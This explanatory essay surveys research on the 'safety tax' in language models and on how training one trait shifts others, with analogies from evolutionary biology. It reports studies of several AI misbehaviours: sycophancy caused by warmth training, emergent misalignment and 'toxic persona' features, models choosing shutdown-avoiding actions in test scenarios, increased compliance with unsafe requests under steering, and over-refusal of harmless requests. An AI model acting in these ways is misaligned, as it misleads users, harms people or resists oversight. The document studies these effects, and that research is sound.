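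*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* credits Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the tax, in 2021. They found that simple alignment methods did not weaken large models. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training on human feedback made small models worse on many standard tests, while large ones improved on some. That same year, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found losses in a large model, InstructGPT, and reduced them by mixing pre-training text into the new training. A later study by Lin and colleagues, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

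A shortage of capacity would explain why small models lose performance and large ones gain it. But size alone has not removed the tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large one in reasoning models with 32 billion parameters.

They fine-tuned a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

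| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model much safer but left it worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason. One plausible cause is that 1,000 copies of the same brief reasoning taught the model to stop thinking early. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites another study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

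Two results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off can be avoided, although they conclude that it seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. When they trained LIMO32B on SafeChain, its accuracy on the science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost capability without becoming safer, so this was not a trade-off. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on the same test, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the training disturbed this model less because the examples resembled its own answers. That explanation fits the finding about KL divergence.

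### Steering the updates away from old abilities

If forgetting causes the tax, methods that protect old abilities should reduce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues applied gradient projection to the openly available models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed gradients on one or two hundred examples each of helpful and truthful answers, recomputing them regularly during training, and removed the components along those gradients from every safety update. The table shows Qwen's scores after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, with and without the projection.

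| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Safety in conversations (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Robustness (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

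Projection recovered nearly all of the lost instruction-following at about the same level of safety, which means that loss was avoidable. But general knowledge fell further than under ordinary training, and only about half of the lost robustness came back. On Llama, safety also improved less with projection. The WildChat score rose from 15.8 to 45.8, compared with 59.4 without projection, much as a fifth of the progress on B is lost in the worked example.

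Simpler remedies worked less well in the same experiment. Averaging Qwen's parameters from before and after training brought the instruction-following score back to 60.4, but the StrongReject score dropped to 73.4. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data gave 56.9 on instruction-following and 73.2 on StrongReject.

Null-space constraints preserve each layer's outputs on ordinary inputs, rather than a loss. A layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights. If a change to the weights gives zero when multiplied by each ordinary input, the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 3) and the only ordinary input is (1, 0). The output is 2, and safety training can change the second weight without affecting it. If (1, 1) is also an ordinary input, every change to the weights alters at least one of the two outputs.

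Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code to find which changes to the models would not affect those abilities, then trained the models with reinforcement learning on safety data alone. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Qwen fell from 41.9% to 19.5%, while its score on a mathematics test went from 74.8% to 75.1%. One rival method cut the attack success rate further, to 15.0%, but halved the mathematics score to 37.2%. The largest loss with null-space constraints was about 3 points, in Llama's ability to follow instructions.

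Niu and colleagues also found a trade-off in their method: as they used more general examples, up to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe. Each additional example leaves fewer free directions for safety training, as the second input does for the single unit. This is an allocation constraint, because a network of fixed size has a limited number of directions, though a wider network would have more.

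### Choosing which parts to train

Attention heads are components of a language model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. Heads specialise, so safety training might do less harm if it changed only some of them. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave each head a conflict score before training. The score is high when the safety gradient opposes the gradient for general tasks and when switching the head off hurts general ability more than it affects refusals. They then used the same data to train either all the heads or a quarter of them.

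| Heads trained | Llama: general | Llama: safety | Qwen: general | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 |

On Llama, training every head lowered general ability by 29 points and gave less safety than training any quarter of them. Training a random quarter recovered 21 of those points, and choosing the heads with the least conflict recovered another 3.5, so most of the improvement came from changing fewer heads. Other parts of the network could evidently do the safety work, as the monitor lizard's throat does part of its breathing.

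Qwen's results are less clear. Training the quarter with the least conflict lowered its general ability by only 3.6 points, but its safety rose to 81.5 instead of 88.7. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third model, Mistral. Because the comparison isn't at equal safety, part of the smaller loss may reflect less safety training.

Several remedies can also work together. Sun, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. They projected the safety gradient whenever it opposed the reasoning gradient, and they chose reasoning problems whose gradients opposed the safety gradient least. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average score on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Without the projection, the model scored 90.6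 instead of 93.1 on a mathematics test.

They describe this as effectively eliminating the tax, but some losses are not visible in the averages. The same 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the two programming tests, and the largest model's score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on general knowledge. The smaller model also refused harmless requests more often, even after training designed to prevent this.

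### Teaching safety during pre-training

Developers can avoid disturbing a finished model by including alignment in its original training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's data consisted of added documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. The team then tested the models on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

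The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

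Capability fell slightly with the added documents. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 49% after post-training and the model with the added documents scored 45%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of base training gave 47%. The losses varied by benchmark. With the documents present throughout, the score on a school science test fell from 85% to 74%, while the instruction-following score did not change.

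Since these models learned about alignment alongside everything else, forgetting is less likely to explain their lower benchmark scores. The alignment documents may have carried less useful information than the rest of the training text. The ordinary data came from a collection that its makers had tuned for some of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run of each kind and could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. Their scenarios test which of two actions a model picks, and a model working as an agent might behave differently.

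### Harmless training that weakens safety

Further training can also make a model forget safe behavior. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training meant to improve mathematics and science more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. The rate also rose in two other reasoning models built from the same original model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that post-training may systematically weaken safety. But the three safest models in that study were all reasoning models, so learning to reason does not have to make a model unsafe.

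Even brief training on ordinary material can weaken a model's safety. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe earlier studies in which safety fell sharply after fewer than 100 training steps on standard instruction data, and others in which training on mathematics problems was enough to reduce it. They also cite evidence that safety depends on a small part of a network, since deleting a particular 3% of the weights destroyed it while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect.

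These findings are puzzling because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An update from training on mathematics should therefore barely change the model along the few directions that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues argue that the updates may start out perpendicular to those directions and then turn towards them.

As an example, suppose a network has two parameters, *x* and *y*. Its safety loss is ½λ*y*², which depends only on *y* and is zero at *y* = 0. If λ is large, even a small change in *y* from 0 raises this loss sharply. The loss on the new task is −*x* + *cxy*, and training on that task starts at (0, 0).

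The gradient of the new loss is (−1 + *cy*, *cx*), which is (−1, 0) at the start. Training therefore increases *x* and leaves *y* alone, and anyone who compared the gradients at this point would find no conflict. But after a training time *t*, meaning the step size times the number of steps, *x* has grown to about *t*. The slope for *y* is now about *ct*, so *y* has drifted to about −½*ct*². The safety loss is then

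½λ × (½*ct*²)² = λ*c*²*t*⁴ / 8

When damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage, so safety can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training on a new task, under three conditions. Safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the new task's gradient must start out nearly at right angles to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss must turn the training path towards them.

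Their experiments support parts of the argument. In two language models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters along the directions that matter for safety. When they trained all the parameters, this measure separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not, with one exception. It did not separate them when they trained LoRA adapters. They did not measure the turning because that required too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested in real networks.

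### Why a fixed projection fails over long runs

The two-parameter network also shows why a projection computed only once offers little protection. At the start, the safety loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and there is nothing to project away. In a larger network, the directions that matter for safety also change as the parameters change, so a list of directions to avoid made at the start gradually goes out of date.

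Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw this when they protected general abilities during safety training. Qwen scored 3.4 on short factual questions when they recomputed the gradients every five steps, but only 1.5 when they used gradients from the start of training, which was no better than using no projection.

Frequent updating should fix much of the problem. In the two-parameter network, the safety loss acquires a slope as soon as *y* moves. The two gradients then have a negative dot product, and a fresh projection stops the drift. Sun, Liu and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that remains if training recomputes the projection at every step. For *N* equal steps that cover a total distance *D*, their limit becomes

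tax ≤ *L* *D*² / (2*N*)

where *L* measures how sharply the protected loss can curve. Covering the same distance in twice as many steps halves the limit. The error from curvature is therefore a cost of taking large steps, and a developer can reduce it by spending more computation. The proof assumes exact gradients for everything worth protecting, whereas real methods estimate them from small samples, and an ability missing from the sample gets no protection.

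Springer and colleagues call the fragility of alignment "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent". That is too strong, because their theorem describes training on the new task alone. If the loss also includes safety examples, any drift in *y* produces a gradient that pushes *y* back. Similarly, the bacteria would probably have kept more of their ability to live on other foods if the researchers had sometimes fed them something other than glucose.

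### Is the tax a constraint or a side effect?

Most of the loss of ability that researchers have measured after safety training is a side effect of the training method. Llama lost 29 points of general ability under one procedure and 5 under another, and the second procedure made it slightly safer, so at least 24 of the 29 points were avoidable. In terms of the four conditions from the lizard case, these networks had slack, other parts that could take over, or both.

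It is harder to say whether the remaining loss of a few points is avoidable. Every remedy left some loss on at least one test or gave up some safety. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which have less capacity for two abilities than the leading models do, so part of the loss may come from limited capacity and would shrink in larger models. Some of it may also be noise. One of Huang and colleagues' three reasoning tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than 3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

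Some wrongful refusals are unavoidable because the request doesn't state the user's purpose. Nobody has found a comparable reason why safety training must reduce a model's mathematical ability or general knowledge. If the loss stayed the same, at a fixed level of safety, as researchers trained larger and larger models on safety and general tasks together, that would be evidence that such a reason exists.

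## One internal change that shifts several behaviours

A shared signal can link an animal's traits even when they use different body parts and do not compete for energy. Testosterone, for example, circulates in the blood and acts on every tissue that has receptors for it, so it can increase a male's muscle mass and aggression but also the number of parasites he carries. Garland and colleagues call such substances integrator molecules. Biologists disagree about why the parasites increase. One hypothesis is that testosterone and related hormones weaken the immune system, but the evidence is mixed.

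Language models seem to have internal signals that work similarly. When researchers train or adjust a model to change one trait, for example its friendliness, they may also change its accuracy or its willingness to do harm.

### Traits that share a gene

Pleiotropy occurs when one gene influences several traits. According to *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, the gene's product may act on several targets or belong to a metabolic pathway with several downstream effects. Traits can also occur together because of linkage, in which separate genes sit close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. The reshuffling of chromosomes in each generation eventually separates linked genes, but it cannot separate two effects of one gene.

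Selection may still be able to change two traits relative to each other, to some extent, even when they have a strong genetic link. In a wild radish flower, the pollen-bearing anthers stand on stalks inside a tube formed by the petals. The lengths of stalk and tube have a genetic correlation of 0.85, which comes from pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage. *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish* (Conner, Mills and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that selected on the difference between the two lengths for 11 generations. Two lines of plants came from parents whose anthers stuck out furthest, two from parents whose anthers stuck out least, and two control lines from parents chosen at random. The distance the anthers stuck out evolved rapidly in the selected lines.

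A little arithmetic shows why this was possible. If two traits have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

If two traits each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.85, the difference between them has variance 0.3σ², compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated traits. The correlation therefore removed 85% of the variation that breeders could have used to change one trait relative to the other, but the remaining 15% was enough.

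Natural selection had probably created the link between stalk length and tube length. The small bees that visit these flowers remove the most pollen when the anthers stick out by an intermediate amount, which favours plants whose stalks and tubes match. The breeders selected for a mismatch instead, and the two lengths diverged, although the same genes may still affect both.

Some links between behaviours are lopsided. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes self-copying computer programs that evolved to perform logical operations. The instructions for a simple operation were often a subset of those for a harder one. A mutation in the shared instructions could therefore damage both operations, while a mutation in the harder operation's other instructions damaged only that operation.

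### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style changes what a model says. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the warm replies and compared each with its original version.

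| Test | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (MASK Disinformation) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy.

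Several checks suggest that the training did not simply damage the models. Scores on mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

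In the most informative control, "cold" training, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, also tended to raise errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of warmth training.

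However, the warm replies may have taught the model more than tone. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions for rewriting the replies, which specified the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained on such replies could easily start validating the user's beliefs as well.

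### Was it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment needed another control that used the same conversations with their original replies. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

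| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 |

Training on the original replies lowered performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between chatty, multi-turn training data and short factual tests, so the loss is a case of forgetting.

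Shi and colleagues' result does not explain why cold training on the same kind of conversations did so little harm in the first study. The studies' methods may explain why their results differ. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, so forgetting may have hidden a smaller effect of tone. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the first study's warm models also did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test. Their sycophancy test could show little decline, because Llama resisted the user's opinion on only 3.7% of questions before training. Fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations can evidently reduce accuracy without changing tone, but warmth probably has an effect of its own, at least in larger models answering in their own words.

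### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic answers to general questions, a side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters.

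Training on secure code did not cause the wider change in behaviour, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material, so flawed code alone is not enough. One explanation is that the models learned what kind of assistant gives people dangerous code without warning them, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Later work found internal signals that fit this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models before and after such training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into features. The training had strengthened features that represent misaligned characters. One of them, a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it directly made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

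In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting single features returned misaligned models almost to normal. These features are the closest thing to a hormone that researchers have found in a network, because changing the level of one signal shifts behaviour across many subjects.

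*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the spread contested. It cites evidence that results on the usual measure change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that this measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability.

Claims about recovery need care too. *Persona Features* reports that a little fine-tuning on harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the apparent recovery to differences in the length of the training replies. After they corrected for length, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

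### Finding the direction of a trait

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the signal for a trait from a plain description of it. They call the result a persona vector. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) and a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explain the procedure, which works as follows for sycophancy:

1. Write several pairs of instructions. One of each pair tells the model to flatter the user, and the other tells it not to.
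2. Have the model answer questions under both instructions.
3. At one layer, record the list of numbers that represents the text, and average it over all the tokens of each answer.
4. Average these lists over the flattering answers and over the others, and subtract:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 0), the persona vector would be (2, 1). Real ones have thousands of entries.

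To steer a model, a developer adds a multiple of the vector to the layer's numbers while the model is writing:

new activity = old activity + *s* × persona vector

A positive strength *s* increases the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The parameters stay as they were.

Superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap, suggests why steering has side effects. If a persona vector of length 1 overlaps by 0.03 with the direction of an unrelated feature, steering at a strength of 10 changes that feature's reading by 0.3, and the model's other abilities depend on thousands of such readings.

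### How much steering is worth its cost?

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how the benefit and the cost grow with the strength *s*, taking positive *s* as the desired direction. They score behaviour from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned) and prove that

behaviour ≥ tanh(*ks* + *c*)

Here *k* measures how well the steering separates good answers from bad ones, and the model's behaviour without steering determines *c*. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. It is nearly straight in the middle, so a model that starts near the middle of the curve improves in proportion to *s* at first.

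They measure usefulness by the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If this is *P* without steering, their upper limit, leaving out two constants that loosen it, is

usefulness ≤ *P* / (1 + (1 − *P*)*q*²*s*²/2)

where *q* measures how much noise the steering adds. For small *s*, the loss grows with the square of *s*.

The square appears because Wolf and colleagues assume that steering pushes unrelated answers up or down at random. If it pushes one wrong answer up by 0.2 on a logarithmic scale and another down by 0.2, the first becomes 1.22 times as likely relative to the right answer and the second 0.82 times, an average increase of 2%. Doubling the pushes to 0.4 changes the factors to 1.49 and 0.67 and raises the average increase to 8%, four times as much.

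Wolf and colleagues do not combine the two curves into one score, but a developer can do so by deciding how much usefulness matters compared with behaviour. For weak steering, the net benefit is then roughly

*as* − *bs*²

The benefit, *as* − *bs*², has slope *a* − 2*bs*, so it peaks at *s* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that strength. Some steering is always worthwhile in this model, because the first term is larger than the second when *s* is small.

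However, the peak can be badly wrong. The table treats the two limits as exact and uses plausible values (*k* = 0.5, *q* = 0.5 and *P* = 60%) for a model whose behaviour score starts at 0.

| Strength *s* | Behaviour score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 14% |

In this example *a* is 0.5. If usefulness and behaviour count equally, *b* is 0.03 and the formula gives a best steering strength of 8.3, at which the model hardly ever answers correctly. The full curves give about 3.1, because behaviour cannot rise above 1. If usefulness counts ten times as much as behaviour, the formula gives 0.83 and the full curves give 0.77. The simple formula is therefore reliable only when the strength it gives is low.

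It also fails for a model whose behaviour starts close to −1, where the S-curve is almost flat and weak steering barely changes the behaviour. It fails again when the side effects are not random, as when a persona vector pushes directly against the right answers. Usefulness then falls in proportion to *s* from the start, and even weak steering may do more harm than good.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters, both curves had roughly the predicted shapes. A strength of 2.5 was enough to move behaviour from negative to positive, with only a moderate loss on knowledge questions. The size of the loss also depends on the method. *CANS* (2026) adjusts selected units in the network and reports a loss of 3.56 points of general capability on Llama 3, compared with 8.56 for a rival method with similar control over safety.

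### Steering during training

Preventative steering adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait while the model is being fine-tuned and removes it afterwards. If fitting the training data requires some sycophancy and the vector already supplies it, the parameters need to change less to produce it. Similarly, men who take testosterone as a drug produce less of their own.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They taught it 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training, which also made it more likely to make things up. They then used each kind of steering at the strength that brought this tendency back to its earlier level.

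| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Steering while the model answers | 37% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering the model while it answered also substantially reduced its general knowledge, whereas steering during training left that knowledge intact. The large loss on new facts suggests that the side effects were not random. Chen and Arditi point out that new facts and inventions look alike to the model, since its earlier training gave it no reason to state either. A vector that suppresses one is likely to suppress the other.

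A model's other behaviours can change even when its general knowledge score stays intact. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination (inventing false statements) and steered the models against it during training. They also measured how often attackers could get harmful answers.

| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
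|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering affected refusals much more than hallucination, its intended target. General knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 points in any series of tests. The side effect on refusals was welcome here, and part of it may have restored refusals that the hallucination data seem to have weakened.

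Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less predictable effects. In Llama, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen model, results on one safety test did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

### Are the links necessary?

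Warmth does not require agreement, since a kind doctor can tell a patient that he is wrong about his illness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models link warmth with agreement because people often do. In human writing, people who use friendly language tend to soften the truth and avoid contradicting others. Human raters may strengthen the link if they reward warm answers over correct ones.

The evidence on emergent misalignment also suggests that the link between behaviours comes from human text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that caused emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activity before the narrow training can be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions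 will be afterwards, so part of the pattern was already there. Neither result shows that a model trained without such stories would lack the link. The alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closer, because adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the original training text changed how models behaved.

A learned link can still be hard to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules on the same narrow data and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. If every warm reply in the training data also agrees with the user, a model that has learned only to be warm fits the data as well as one that has also learned to agree. The training examples have to separate the traits, as the radish breeders separated stalk from tube by choosing the plants in which the two differed most.

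Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 questions and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers, one always warm and the other in a tone that suited the task. The second set was direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows how often models trained on each set gave honest answers under pressure.

| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
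|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so the difference for DeepSeek may be chance. For the other two models, uniform warmth clearly did worse than a varied tone on the same questions, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. Varying the tone had drawbacks, since the always-warm models received the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons and Llama's programming score fell from 43% to 32%. Most of the sycophancy also remained, as Llama resisted the user's opinion only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

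Shi and colleagues gave each kind of task a single tone, so a model trained on their data mainly learns when to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that express disagreement warmly, such as those of skilled therapists. This would test more directly whether a model can do both at once.

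## Natural selection compared with gradient training

In natural selection, heritable variants arise at random, whether or not they would help the animal, and those whose carriers leave more offspring become common. Gradient training instead calculates which way to move every parameter. This difference suggests an objection to using animals as a model for networks. Perhaps animals have trade-offs only because evolution is a poor optimiser, and a process that optimises directly can avoid them.

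Some trade-offs exist whether a system was produced by natural selection or gradient training. An iguana breathes badly at speed because running and breathing need its ribs to move in incompatible ways, and an engineer who built the same animal from scratch would face the same conflict. Likewise, if two tasks need different values of the same parameter, they conflict whatever algorithm sets it. The search process does affect which designs a system can reach, how quickly it reaches them, and what happens to properties that nothing selects for.

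### How selection on one trait changes another

Biologists usually predict the response to selection on several traits with an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979. Reeve, in *Predicting long-term response to selection*, gives it as

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. The diagonal entries of the matrix G measure each trait's genetic variation, and the other entries measure how much two traits vary together because of shared or linked genes.

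Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of −0.8. The equation then becomes

Δz₁ = β₁ − 0.8β₂

Δz₂ = β₂ − 0.8β₁

| Selection on the two traits (β₁, β₂) | Change in the two traits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.3) |
| (1, 0.8) | (0.36, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) |

In the second row, selection favours both traits, but the second one falls because stronger selection on the first lowers it more than direct selection raises it. Fitness still rises, by 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* calls such cases fitness trade-offs, meaning that selection acts on genetically correlated traits in contradictory ways.

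Both traits can still improve, so this is not a trade-off in the strict sense. In the last row, equal selection raises both by 0.2, a fifth of the gain if they were uncorrelated. Both traits rise whenever β₂ is between 0.8 and 1.25 times β₁. A joint gain is impossible for two traits only if their correlation is −1. The changes are then β₁ − β₂ and β₂ − β₁, which always add up to zero.

With more traits, weaker correlations can have the same effect. Suppose three traits each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of −0.5. The first trait changes by β₁ − 0.5β₂ − 0.5β₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. These changes add up to zero under any selection, so the three traits can never all rise together. A biologist who examined the traits two at a time would find only moderate correlations and could miss the constraint.

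Walling, Morrissey and colleagues (2014), in *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, looked for constraints of this kind in wild red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. They used records of 2,557 deer to study four traits in each sex: survival to breeding age, age at first breeding, yearly breeding success and adult lifespan. They compared the responses that Lande's equation predicts when G includes the links between traits and when those links are set to zero. One of their measures was the angle between the direction of selection and the predicted response. In the second row of the table above, this angle is 53°, and it would be zero without the correlation.

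The deer study found only limited evidence that links between traits constrain evolution. Walling and colleagues point out that samples from wild populations are modest and family trees incomplete, so their study could have missed a moderate constraint. Still, evidence for such constraints is surprisingly scarce, given that theory had led biologists to expect them almost everywhere.

Lande's equation is also mainly useful for short-term prediction. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, notes that the starting variances usually give satisfactory predictions for a few generations, but lose nearly all their predictive power once selection has changed gene frequencies substantially. A correlation of −0.8 today may therefore change over a hundred generations.

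### The same equation for a gradient step

A gradient step has nearly the same form. Suppose two of a network's abilities have scores that depend on the parameters, with gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂, and a developer trains the network to raise a weighted sum of the scores with weights β₁ and β₂. A step of size η changes the parameters by

η(β₁*g*₁ + β₂*g*₂)

The change in each score is approximately the dot product of its own gradient with this step:

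Δz₁ ≈ η(β₁ *g*₁·*g*₁ + β₂ *g*₁·*g*₂)

Δz₂ ≈ η(β₁ *g*₁·*g*₂ + β₂ *g*₂·*g*₂)

If *K* is the table of dot products, these two lines are Δz ≈ ηKβ, which is Lande's equation with ηK in place of G.

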